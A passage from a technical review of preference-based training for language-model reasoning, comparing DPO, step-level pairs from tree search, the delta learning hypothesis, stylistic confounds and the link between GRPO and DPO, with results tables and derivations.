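The source of the questions mattered more than the ranking. A model trained on ReClor's own 4,638 questions, with PRM-ranked pairs, scored 53.5% on ReClor, eight points below the model trained on LogiQA-v2. Jiao and colleagues suggest that ReClor questions give less practice because many need only one step of reasoning per option.

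The trained 7-billion-parameter model also beat GPT-3.5-Turbo (45.4%) and Mixtral-8×7B (49.5%) on LogiQA-v2, but not GPT-4-Turbo, which got 70.0% on the first 250 questions. These comparisons favour the trained model because it had been trained on thousands of similar questions, while the others were given one worked example, and because answers in the wrong format counted as mistakes.

### Whether the explanations improved

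A higher score could come from better guessing, so Jiao and colleagues also compared the written reasoning of two models, one trained with the PRM-ranked pairs and one without. For each of 261 questions that both models had answered correctly, GPT-4 chose the better solution or declared a tie. Overall, it preferred the solution from the model trained with ranked pairs on 67.8% of the questions. It judged that model's solution more reasonable on 52.5% and more concise on nearly 60%.

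The preference for shorter solutions is expected because multiplying step scores penalises length. It may also explain part of the overall result, because concision was one of GPT-4's criteria.

One example from the paper shows how much room for improvement remained, because both models' solutions passed the outcome check despite contradictory reasoning. P argues that a legislator needs a party's support to be effective, and Q objects that the current legislator has such support and is ineffective. The correct answer, A, is that Q has mistaken a necessary condition for a sufficient one. The model trained without ranked pairs called all four options incorrect and then answered A. The model trained with ranked pairs explained the argument more briefly and clearly, but it also chose A after writing that Q does not misinterpret P's claim, which contradicts that answer.

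### Small gains in mathematics

The same method improved results much less in mathematics, with one exception. Jiao and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on 25,000 questions and DeepSeekMath-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics, on 55,000.

| Model and test | Before DPO | After DPO | After DPO with PRM-ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B on GSM8K | 45.8% | 50.6% | 52.8% |
| Gemma-2B on MATH | 14.1% | 16.0% | 15.7% |
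| DeepSeekMath-7B on GSM8K | 82.3% | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B on MATH | 45.1% | 46.3% | 46.8% |

The exception is the weak model's 7-point gain on school problems. The stronger model gained nothing on those problems and 1.7 points on MATH. Even these figures may slightly overstate the gains, because Jiao and colleagues chose which saved version of each model to report based on its score on GSM8K or MATH.

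They think Gemma-2B was too weak at MATH for its rollouts to give reliable labels. DeepSeekMath already solved most GSM8K problems, so it had fewer mistakes to learn from.

### Several rounds of preference training

Pang and colleagues got larger gains in mathematics by repeating the process and changing the loss. They started from Llama-2-70B-chat and used only pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, without a PRM. The model wrote 30 solutions for each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems. They added the dataset's human-written solution so that every problem had a correct one, then made ten pairs per problem. They trained on these pairs with DPO plus the supervised term, had the new model write fresh solutions, and repeated. Each round used the previous round's model as the reference model.

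| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| Plain DPO, one round | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO with supervised term, round 1 | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| Round 2 | 78.0% | 86.2% | 19.9% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% | 86.7% | 20.8% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% | not run | not run |

The gains came partly from fresh solutions, not just from more data. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8% on GSM8K, while a second round gave 78.0%. Imitation with twice the data reached only 66.9%.

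Each round improved the model less than the one before. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the number of training pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000, because the model now answered some questions correctly in every attempt. Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature in later rounds to get more wrong solutions. They never added new problems, which probably also limited the gains.

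The supervised term was essential in these experiments. Without it, one round of DPO did worse than imitation on GSM8K and left the MATH score almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions before plain DPO did not help in mathematics either, and the MATH score fell to 10.5%, below that of the untrained model.

However, *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that the same term made its models worse. Its best model had three passes of supervised fine-tuning before three rounds of preference training. The paper concludes that the term helps when the starting model has not yet learned its fine-tuning data well, and otherwise narrows the model's range of solutions too much. This explanation fits the result for Llama-2-70B-chat, which had no such preparation. It fits *GroupDPO* less well, since that paper's Olmo 3 model was already strong but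 collapsed without the term. The safest course is to test models trained with and without the term on held-out problems.

*Building Math Agents* also tested how many solutions to sample per problem in each round. Its version of Gemma-7B scored 49.2% on MATH with 6 solutions and 51.2% with either 12 or 30. When all 30 came from the current policy instead of the usual mixture of sources, it scored 49.5%. A wider range of solutions helped more than a larger number of similar ones, as in the early work on rejection sampling.

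All these starting models are weak by current standards. After four rounds of training, Llama-2-70B-chat scored lower on GSM8K than Qwen-2.5-7B, a model a tenth its size, scored without such training in Kurtulush's tests. The comparisons between training methods are still informative, but the size of the gains is a poor guide to how much current models would improve.

### Learning from the branches a search rejects

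Jiao and colleagues proposed training as a replacement for search, but they didn't compare it with any baseline that used search while answering questions. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Chain of Preference Optimization*.

The search, called tree of thoughts, has the model write ten candidates for the next step, judge whether each is likely to help, and keep the best five. The model repeats this until it has selected complete solutions. Each step on a selected path is labelled as chosen, and the alternatives that branched from the same point are labelled as rejected. DPO then trains the model on these pairs one step at a time. The method uses no answer key, so the labels depend entirely on the model's own judgement.

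The tests covered seven datasets for question answering, fact checking and arithmetic. The training pairs came from at most 200 questions per dataset. These are the average scores.

| Model | Tree search at question time | Imitating the selected paths | Step preferences from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 39.1% | 38.3% | 40.9% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 45.8% | 43.1% | 45.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8% | 45.8% | 49.1% |

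Training on step preferences raised the average score by 4.3 points over the untrained model and by 2.7 points over a model trained to imitate the same search. On average, the preference-trained model matched or slightly beat the search itself, which took about 57 times as long per question. This is good evidence that training can give a model the benefit of a modest search without running the search for each question, at least on questions similar to those in the training set.

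Zhang and colleagues found that the model did better when they paired more of the preferred steps with rejected alternatives. Rejecting only the lowest-rated alternative worked about as well as rejecting all of them. Pairs of whole paths worked worse than step pairs, and even worse than imitation. This may be because paths from one tree often share a long opening, which made up 28% of their length in one dataset, and identical openings cancel in the DPO loss. With step pairs, the model still learns from the choices made inside that opening. This explanation needs more support, because the drop from using whole paths was only about 1.5 points on one small test. Training on fewer than 80 questions left the model worse than before.

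### Step pairs from Monte Carlo tree search

Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, used a more elaborate search, of the kind that AlphaZero used for board games. The search builds its tree over many passes. At each point s, it follows the step a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · p(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s′))

Q is the current estimate of how good the step is, p is the policy's probability for it (adjusted for length), N(s) is the number of visits to the current point, N(s′) is the number of visits to the point the step leads to, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for steps the search has rarely tried. Suppose the search has visited the start of the pens problem nine times and c is 1. A step with Q = 0.6, p = 0.5 and eight visits scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 3/9, or about 0.77. An untried step with Q = 0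 and p = 0.3 scores 0.9, so the search tries it next.

When a pass reaches an answer, the search updates the Q values along the path. The reward combines the outcome check with the model's own confidence that the working is correct. At each depth, the candidate with the highest Q becomes the chosen step and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected step. The loss also accounts for uncertainty in these labels. For example, if the search visited the chosen step nine times and the rejected one once, the loss assumes a 10% chance that the label is wrong.

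Xie and colleagues applied this to Mistral-7B after supervised fine-tuning on about 540,000 mathematics and programming problems.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 75.9% | 28.9% |
| Tree pairs, all from the initial model | 79.9% | 31.9% |
| Whole-trajectory pairs, from the latest model | 79.7% | 32.9% |
| Tree pairs, from the latest model | 80.7% | 32.2% |
| Tree pairs, with reference solutions in the search | 81.8% | 34.7% |

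The paper's headline scores are in the last row, where the search had access to worked solutions. Without them, and with similar amounts of computation, the tree pairs were a point better than whole-trajectory pairs on GSM8K and 0.7 points worse on MATH. Preference training improved the model in every case, but in mathematics the tree added little. Label quality seems to have been the constraint, because the worked solutions raised the accuracy of the training signals from 81.2% to 97.9%. The SFT baseline learned from an outside dataset rather than from the paths the search found, so the experiment doesn't separate preference learning from imitation as cleanly as *Chain of Preference Optimization* does.

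Tree pairs made a larger difference on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, where training on them gave a score of 74.8%, compared with 63.1% for whole-trajectory pairs. Yet a model trained to answer without reasoning scored 79.3%. Xie and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning introduces errors when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. In one example, the models had to say what the atmosphere gains as people clear a rain forest. The starting model correctly answered carbon. The trained model reasoned that carbon would rise, that more carbon would make plants grow, and that the atmosphere would therefore gain oxygen.

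### Correcting the first mistake without a tree

The Step-DPO method of Lai and colleagues produces step pairs with fewer resources. It needs no tree search, only a person or GPT-4 to find the first mistake in each wrong solution.

Lai and colleagues made about 10,000 such pairs. Training on them for fewer than 500 steps raised the MATH scores of models with more than 70 billion parameters by nearly 3 points. Qwen2-72B-Instruct reached 70.8% on MATH and 94.0% on GSM8K, far above the models in the other 2024 experiments. The gain is useful for so little data, particularly as they report that plain DPO helped only marginally on such problems. Correct steps written by the model itself worked better than steps written by people or GPT-4, which were less like its usual output.

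Later work finds the mistakes in other ways. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which uses Step-DPO as a baseline, replaces GPT-4 with a process reward model trained on rollouts. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes CausalFlow, a method for AI agents that carry out long tasks. CausalFlow changes individual steps of a failed attempt to find the one that caused the failure, then pairs that step with a corrected version. Testing a step this way gives more direct evidence of its importance than a judge's opinion does, but it requires running the task again.

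### Small models and large searches

*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took tree search much further. It uses two small models, a policy that writes solutions and a PRM that guides the search. Each step contains an explanation and Python code, which the system runs to check the step. This can catch the multiplication that gives 9 instead of 8, but a correct calculation can still rest on a misreading of the problem.

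The search produces verified solutions for the policy to imitate and comparisons between better and worse steps for training the PRM. The two improved models then search again and solve harder problems. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), four rounds of this process, starting from 747,000 problems, produced millions of solutions. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the system scored 90.0% on MATH, higher than OpenAI's o1-preview, and solved 53.3% of the problems on the AIME competition.

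rStar-Math shows that a small model can generate much of its own training material for competition problems if it has a reliable check on its steps and a great deal of computation. Its scores do not show that training can replace search, because the policy still searches at question time with the PRM's guidance. They also don't measure what preferences add to imitation, since the policy learns by imitation and the comparisons train the PRM.

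### Results with stronger models

The research from 2025 and 2026 still reports gains from preference training, but it offers fewer clean comparisons with imitation. *GPO* concentrates training on the steps that most affect the result. Its version of DPO beat plain DPO on all seven scores, by 1 to 7 points. The two largest gains were from 20.00% to 26.67%, which would be just two more problems on a 30-problem test.

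Some researchers now refresh the preference pairs during training, an approach called semi-online DPO. In *SVSR*, Qian, Su and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images and text. They first fine-tuned the model on solutions in which GPT-4o had checked and corrected its own mistakes. At regular intervals during DPO, the current policy wrote several solutions to each question, and a stronger model ranked them by their answers, logic and self-checking. The best pairs replaced older ones in the training data, while the reference model stayed fixed.

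Qian and colleagues report that refreshed pairs worked better than a fixed set, and that the trained model beat competing methods on three mathematics tests. It also improved on AI2D, a test about diagrams that was not part of the mathematics training. The advantage of refreshed pairs agrees with Pang and colleagues' finding that fresh solutions help more than extra old ones. But Pang and colleagues used an answer key to identify the model's correct solutions, while Qian and colleagues used a stronger model to choose the pairs. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the stronger model's choices rather than the trained model's own trial and error.

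Comparing gains across these projects is risky. In *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 300 papers and warned that an apparent improvement in reasoning can come from the prompt, the checker or the structure of a particular test. Comparisons within a project are more reliable, and in most of those with a matched imitation baseline, training on preference pairs worked better. The advantage was 3.7 points for Jiao and colleagues in logic, 2.7 for Zhang and colleagues across their seven datasets, and 7.9 for Pang and colleagues on GSM8K after one round, but only 0.9 on MATH. All of those models were weak by present standards. The best evidence for a strong model comes from Olmo 3, which still improved with preference pairs after further imitation had started to make it worse.

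## What do models learn from the preference labels?

In the Olmo 3 project, Ettinger and colleagues had a large set of solutions by Qwen3 32B, but their 7-billion-parameter model could no longer learn by copying them. They paired each solution with one to the same problem by Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size, and trained their model on the pairs with DPO. The table compares copying the Qwen3 32B solutions with training on the pairs, both starting from the same development version of the model.

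| Model or training | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Precise instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen solutions | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B before this training | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| After more SFT on the chosen solutions | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
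| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Copying lowered the score on all ten tests, while DPO raised seven and lowered three. The dataset has 200,000 pairs, including about 19,000 in mathematics and 23,000 in programming. The larger model's solution is always the chosen one, whether or not its answer is right. For earlier models, the institute had a judge rank responses from many different models. That was harder here because few open models showed their full reasoning.

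Ettinger and colleagues suspect that copying failed because Qwen3 32B's solutions were worse than the ones Olmo 3 had already learned from. That is possible even though Qwen3 32B scores well above Olmo 3, since Guha and colleagues found that the highest-scoring model is not always the best teacher. But worse solutions wouldn't explain why the same solutions became useful when paired with even worse ones.

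### Learning from the gap

The recipe comes from Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They propose that a model can learn from the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair, which they call the delta, even if neither response is better than what the model already writes. Training the model to copy the chosen response would then have no effect or make it worse, but preference training could make its responses better than both of those in the pair. They hypothesize only that some pairs have this effect.

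Their simplest experiment measured the number of sections with bold headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. Fine-tuning it on responses with three sections lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three sections to two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. It had learned to add headings but not when to stop. When the labels were reversed, the average fell to 1.1, and when both responses in each pair had three sections, it hardly changed.

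Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. The standard preference data for this model, the Tülu 3 dataset, used responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 of GPT-4o ratings. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with pairs from two small models, always labelling the larger model's response as preferred.

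| Preference data (chosen over rejected) | Average of 11 tests | GSM8K, chosen model | GSM8K, trained model | MATH, chosen model | MATH, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | – | 76.0 | – | 31.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 66.2 | 79.8 | 41.6 | 39.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 75.7 | 81.5 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 77.7 | 83.4 | 63.1 | 42.6 |
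| Tülu 3 dataset | 63.0 | several models | 84.2 | several models | 42.6 |

The best small pair matched the expensive dataset. Not all of these gains support the hypothesis. On MATH, every chosen model was better than the model being trained, so the trained model could have learned from good examples in the ordinary way. The clearest support comes from GSM8K with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where the trained model gained 3.8 points even though the chosen model was almost ten points weaker.

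Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, got similar results with a more recent model, Qwen3-8B. They made pairs from GSM8K's training questions with three families of smaller models. Training on each family's pairs raised Qwen3-8B's average score on four tests from 72.5% to between 73.3% and 77.2%.

They also checked the labels against the answer key. Exactly one answer was right in only about a fifth of the pairs, and in those the larger model was right about two-thirds of the time. So roughly 7% of all pairs trained the model to prefer a wrong answer to a right one, but it still improved.

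### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier that labels each input yes or no depending on which side of a plane it lies on. Let θ* be the parameters of a perfect classifier, and let α be the cosine of the angle between θ* and another classifier's parameters. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, that classifier's accuracy is 1 − arccos(α)/π. An α of 0.1 gives 53%, 0.3 gives 60% and 0.6 gives 70%.

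Suppose a student with α₀ = 0.6 learns from two teachers, θ_c with α_c = 0.3 and θ_r with α_r = 0.1. For each input, training makes θ_c's answer more likely and θ_r's less likely. Where the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. Over the remaining inputs, the average update points along

v = θ_c/‖θ_c‖ − θ_r/‖θ_r‖

The component of v along θ* is α_c − α_r, or 0.2. It is positive whenever the first teacher is better than the second, even if both are poor. By contrast, a student that copied the 60% teacher would move towards a classifier worse than itself.

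The update also moves the student in other directions, and this can make it worse. The student improves if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · N

where N measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. The left side is 0.128 in this example. For a student with α₀ = 0.9 it would be only 0.038, so a better student has less room for error. When there are many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost at right angles and N is close to zero. Training must also stop in time, before the student learns too much from the teachers' mistakes.

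A few wrong labels need not matter, because the proof requires the chosen teacher to be better only on average. The proof is less reassuring about N, because language models learn from much of the same text, so a student's errors may well resemble its teachers'.

### How wide the gap should be

Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. The trained model's score rose as the average rating gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses also helped little once they were as good as the trained model's own.

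Two of the pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the model worse. Both the chosen and the rejected responses lost probability during training, which is the likelihood displacement described earlier. Geng and colleagues suggest that the rejected responses were much better than the student's own, so making them less likely suppressed good behaviour. Rejected responses from a model as weak as Qwen3 0.6B avoid this problem.

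Preference pairs can fail for reasons other than a narrow gap. Sun and colleagues used pairs from two versions of ZeroSearch, a model trained to search for information, with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters. Training on these pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a search test by 1.3 points. The two versions had been trained with different simulated search engines, and Sun and colleagues think they had learned different habits, so that one was not simply a better version of the other.

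*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) instead finds that the quality of the chosen responses matters most, and that a wider gap between chosen and rejected responses helps largely because it usually comes with better chosen responses. The two views are compatible when the chosen responses are poor. Geng and colleagues' pairs with chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which is much weaker than the trained model, helped less than expected from the size of the gap. But the views conflict once the chosen responses are as good as the model's own. Olmo 3's results don't show which view is right, because its chosen solutions came from a model that was far better than the one that wrote the rejected solutions and also better than Olmo 3.

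### Does the chosen answer have to be right?

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on pairs of reasoning trajectories for mathematics problems. Preferring solutions from one weak model, s1-7B, over those from another, s1-3B, worked about as well as preferring DeepSeek-R1's right solutions over its wrong ones, although nobody had checked the weak models' answers. Training Nemotron-8B to imitate the s1-7B solutions made it worse.

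They then had a single model, Nemotron-4B, write solutions to 3,500 problems and built four sets of preference pairs from them: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. All four sets, including the last, which taught the model to prefer wrong answers, raised its average on seven mathematics tests from about 71.1%. Right over wrong raised it the most, to 73.0%, and wrong over wrong the least, to 71.9%.

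These differences are too small to rank the four sets. The average weights seven tests equally, and two are AIME exams with 30 problems each. Solving one more AIME problem every time would raise the average by about 0.5 points, so the 1.1-point spread equals little more than two problems. When Sun and colleagues repeated their own training with three random seeds, scores on one search test varied by about 3 points. Lee and colleagues also kept the best-performing version from each run. If they used the same tests to choose it, that choice alone could produce a small gain over the starting model.

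Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than from the answer. The reversed pairs do not fit this explanation well, because solutions with wrong answers usually contain worse reasoning too. Geng and colleagues found that reversing the labels made the model worse. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model, its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels reversed, it fell to 63.2. This drop is also small, but reversal had an unmistakable effect in the heading experiment. The four sets therefore show that a modest gain does not require labels that favour right answers over wrong ones, but they are weak evidence that a model can safely learn to prefer wrong answers.

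In another experiment, a judge model, GPT-OSS-120b, scored the reasoning in 16,500 pairs of solutions by s1-32B and s1-3B on five qualities, including step coherence, meaning whether each step follows from the one before. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap in step coherence worked about as well as training on all 16,500.

This is stronger evidence that most of the pairs were unnecessary than that the model learns coherence specifically. Models trained on the full set scored 60% on the harder mathematics tests, and those trained on 5,000 pairs selected for any one of the five qualities came within 0.65 points of that. A random 5,000 might have done as well. The judge's scores for different qualities also overlap. Of the 1,000 pairs with the largest gap in step coherence, 87% were also among the top 1,000 for having a sensible overall strategy.

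s1-3B wrote all the rejected solutions, so using a stronger model to write the chosen ones widened the gap between the two models. This steadily improved scores in science and programming but made little difference in mathematics. Nemotron-8B was already good at mathematics, so it may have had less to learn there.

### When style predicts the label

If DPO teaches whatever separates the chosen text from the rejected text, it will also teach differences unrelated to quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that this is a serious problem when the same two models write every pair.

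Suppose the larger model puts its final answer in bold in 90% of its solutions and the smaller model does so in 30%. Someone who can't read mathematics could guess that the solution with the bold answer is the chosen one, and toss a coin when both or neither have it. The guess is right when only the chosen solution has a bold answer (0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63) and in half of the tied cases (0.34 ÷ 2 = 0.17), for a total of 0.80. In general, if the chosen model has the feature at rate p_c and the rejected model at rate p_r, the accuracy is

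½ + |p_c − p_r| / 2

Drawing both chosen and rejected responses from many models weakens this clue, because a model that often uses bold will sometimes write the rejected response. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't weaken it, because the rates stay the same.

Real pairs contain strong clues of this kind. Qwen3 4B's response was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs, whereas the chosen response was longer in only 55% of pairs in a dataset with many generators and a judge. Two OLMo 2 models had no such difference in length, but their formatting still distinguished them. A simple classifier using eleven formatting features of GSM8K solutions ranked a chosen solution above a rejected one 83% of the time for these models, and every time for another pair of models.

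Curci and colleagues then compared the results of training on different datasets. They took the judged dataset, which has responses from many models, and replaced its responses with those of a single pair of models, repeating this for five pairs. They also built a mixed pool from nine models without a judge, ranking the models by their scores on three tests. The table gives the change in the average score on seven tests, in percentage points. "Best single pair" refers to the highest result among the five pairs.

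| Trained model | Many models, with a judge | Single pair, average of five | Best single pair | Mixed pool, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.32 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.64 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.98 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.80 | +0.06 |

The judged data was much better than the average single pair for three of the four models. With single pairs, the models became about 27 percentage points more accurate at telling chosen responses from rejected ones during training, but their test scores improved less. One would expect this if they were learning an easy clue.

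The case for mixing models is weaker. The mixed pool beat the average single pair for three models but the best single pair for only two. Most of its advantage came from IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions. On the two mathematics tests, it beat the average single pair in only three of eight comparisons. Sun and colleagues also trained on pairs from all three of their model families at once. This gave 74.9%, about the average of the three separate results and below the best. Training on each family separately and merging the parameter changes did better, at 79.3%.

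Curci and colleagues did not retrain without the stylistic clues, so they haven't shown directly that style caused the poor results. They also trained small, instruction-tuned models with at most 8 billion parameters, on short responses written with long reasoning turned off. Olmo 3's solutions are far longer and the gap between its two generators is very large, so how much models learn from style rather than substance could be quite different there.

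Even so, the results of Curci and colleagues conflict with those of Geng and colleagues. Geng and colleagues found that a single pair matched judged data for Tülu 3 and OLMo-2-7B-SFT (55.0 against 54.8). Curci and colleagues found that judged data improved the smaller OLMo2-1B-SFT by 4.8 points, while single pairs left it slightly worse on average. Both groups used supervised-only models and similar prompts, so neither the type of model nor the data obviously explains the difference, but model size may.

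### What wrong trajectories contribute

Using one model to write both solutions in a pair avoids most of this problem, because the chosen and rejected solutions reflect the same tendencies. In the formula, p_c equals p_r for any feature unrelated to correctness, so the feature doesn't predict which solution was chosen. But these solutions can still contain misleading steps.

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, studied such steps in two 7-billion-parameter models. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new mathematics problems with solutions. Each model trained on these, then wrote its own solutions to the same problems and trained on the ones with correct answers. This second round of training helped as much as doubling the number of problems. But adding more correct solutions to a fixed set of problems eventually stopped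 helping, and on GSM8K it made the model worse.

Setlur and colleagues blame spurious steps, which are wrong or irrelevant steps in solutions that still reach the correct answer. In the pens problem, a solution might begin with "12 − 3 = 9", ignore that result, then divide and multiply correctly to get 8. A model that copies this solution learns to write the subtraction, and on another problem it may use the result.

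To test this, they took correct solutions and inserted steps from which the model usually went on to a wrong answer. Every solution still ended correctly, but a model trained on them did worse than before and tended to write more such steps. This is stronger evidence than Lee and colleagues' comparison that models learn from the quality of the steps, because the researchers changed the steps directly and left the final answers unchanged.

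Wrong solutions can reveal which steps are misleading. If the model often fails after "12 − 3 = 9", rollouts from that step will show it, even if the step also appears in some correct solutions. For each problem, Setlur and colleagues collected eight wrong solutions and estimated the value of every step from rollouts. They cut each solution off at the first step with the lowest value and used the shortened version as the rejected response. The chosen response was a complete correct solution.

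With these pairs, DPO did as well as supervised fine-tuning on eight times as many problems. This method needs fewer problems and fewer solutions from expensive models, but it doesn't save computation, because the rollouts take a lot of it. Ordinary DPO, which paired correct solutions with complete wrong ones, did no better than supervised fine-tuning. It penalises the good steps in wrong solutions and also reinforces the spurious steps in correct ones. Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO with ideally chosen step pairs has the same best policy as the advantage-weighted imitation described in *GPO*.

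### Style, substance and the Olmo 3 result

Four of these projects found that training on preference pairs improved a model when training it to copy the chosen texts made it worse, which is good evidence that the model learns from the difference between the two texts. The remaining disagreement is about what that difference contains. Solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter model differ in correctness, coherence, length and formatting, and DPO cannot separate the differences the trainers care about from the rest. Two alternative next steps after the same opening differ in much less, but creating such a pair requires someone to find the mistake or run the rollouts.

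Style alone is unlikely to explain Olmo 3's gain on AIME 2025. Its score, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem, rose from 58.8 to 66.3, and formatting such as bold headings doesn't help a model solve competition problems. Its IFEval score fell by 4.5 points over the same training, so it may also have picked up some unhelpful habits. Some habits are hard to classify as either style or reasoning. If Qwen3 32B checks its work more often than Qwen3 0.6B, then checking predicts the label, and a model that learns to check its work may solve more problems.

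A more direct test would be to have one model rewrite both solutions in each pair in the same format and at a similar length, keeping their reasoning and answers, before training on them. Curci and colleagues consider it impractical to control every stylistic feature in a large, varied dataset, but it should be easier in one that contains only mathematics.

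## Does reinforcement learning on fresh trajectories replace stored preference pairs?

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no stored preference pairs, and the model came within two points of OpenAI's o1 on AIME 2024. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 with DPO on stored pairs and then with reinforcement learning. Stored pairs take less compute to train on, so they are worth keeping if fresh trajectories add little, or if training on the pairs prepares a model for reinforcement learning.

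### From a reward to an update

Reinforcement learning tries to raise the policy's average reward on each problem:

J(θ) = Σ_τ π_θ(τ | x) · r(x, τ)

The gradient of this sum follows from the identity ∇π = π · ∇log π:

∇J(θ) = E_π[ r(x, τ) · ∇log π_θ(τ | x) ]

This average is the policy gradient, and trainers estimate it by sampling a few trajectories from the current policy. Wrong answers that earn 0 contribute nothing to the estimate, as in the earlier comparison with STaR.

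Subtracting a baseline b from every reward makes failed trajectories count in the update. With b = 0.25 in the pens problem, a right trajectory counts +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. Researchers call the difference r − b the advantage. The baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, because ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own trajectories, but it reduces the noise. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula in which the variance of each trajectory's contribution is roughly proportional to Var(r) + E[r]². For a pass-or-fail reward with success rate p, that sum is p(1 − p) + p², which equals p. A baseline of p removes the second term, so the variance falls by 25% when the model succeeds 25% of the time and by 90% when it succeeds 90% of the time.

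PPO gets its baseline from its critic's predictions. It also limits how far each update can go:

J_PPO(θ) = E[ min( ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ ) ]

Here Aₜ is the advantage at token t, and ρₜ is the token's probability under the policy in training divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. If ε is 0.2 and a token in a good trajectory started with a probability of 0.10, the objective stops rising once the probability reaches 0.12. This limit, known as clipping, lets trainers make several updates from one batch of trajectories.

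The critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It must also predict the final reward from an unfinished solution, which is hard because, as *DeepSeek-R1* points out, a model writing a long solution may later revise or contradict its opening. DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on MATH problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with the setting λ at its usual 0.95, but nearly as well with λ at 1. A lower λ makes the advantages depend more on the critic's predictions for later tokens, so PPO did better when it relied less on the critic.

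### The group as a baseline

GRPO has no critic. For K trajectories sampled for the same problem, the advantage of each is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_K)) / std(r₁, …, r_K)

In the pens problem, two of the eight trajectories reach the right answer. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. The sound and lucky solutions each get an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and the six failures each get −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. GRPO therefore reinforces the lucky solution as much as the sound one.

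Now let m trajectories be right and n wrong, with m + n = K, and write g_i for ∇log π_θ(τ_i | x). Every right trajectory has an advantage of √(n/m) and every wrong one has −√(m/n). Without clipping, the group's gradient is

(1/K) Σ A_i g_i = (1/K)( m√(n/m) · ḡ⁺ − n√(m/n) · ḡ⁻ ) = (√(mn)/K) · ( ḡ⁺ − ḡ⁻ )

where ḡ⁺ is the mean gradient of the right trajectories and ḡ⁻ that of the wrong ones. The difference between the two means is also the average of g_w − g_l over every pair of a right trajectory and a wrong one. The pens problem has 12 such pairs, the same 12 that Jiao and colleagues' first rule would give to DPO. The DPO gradient is also a sum of terms g_w − g_l, each with a positive weight.

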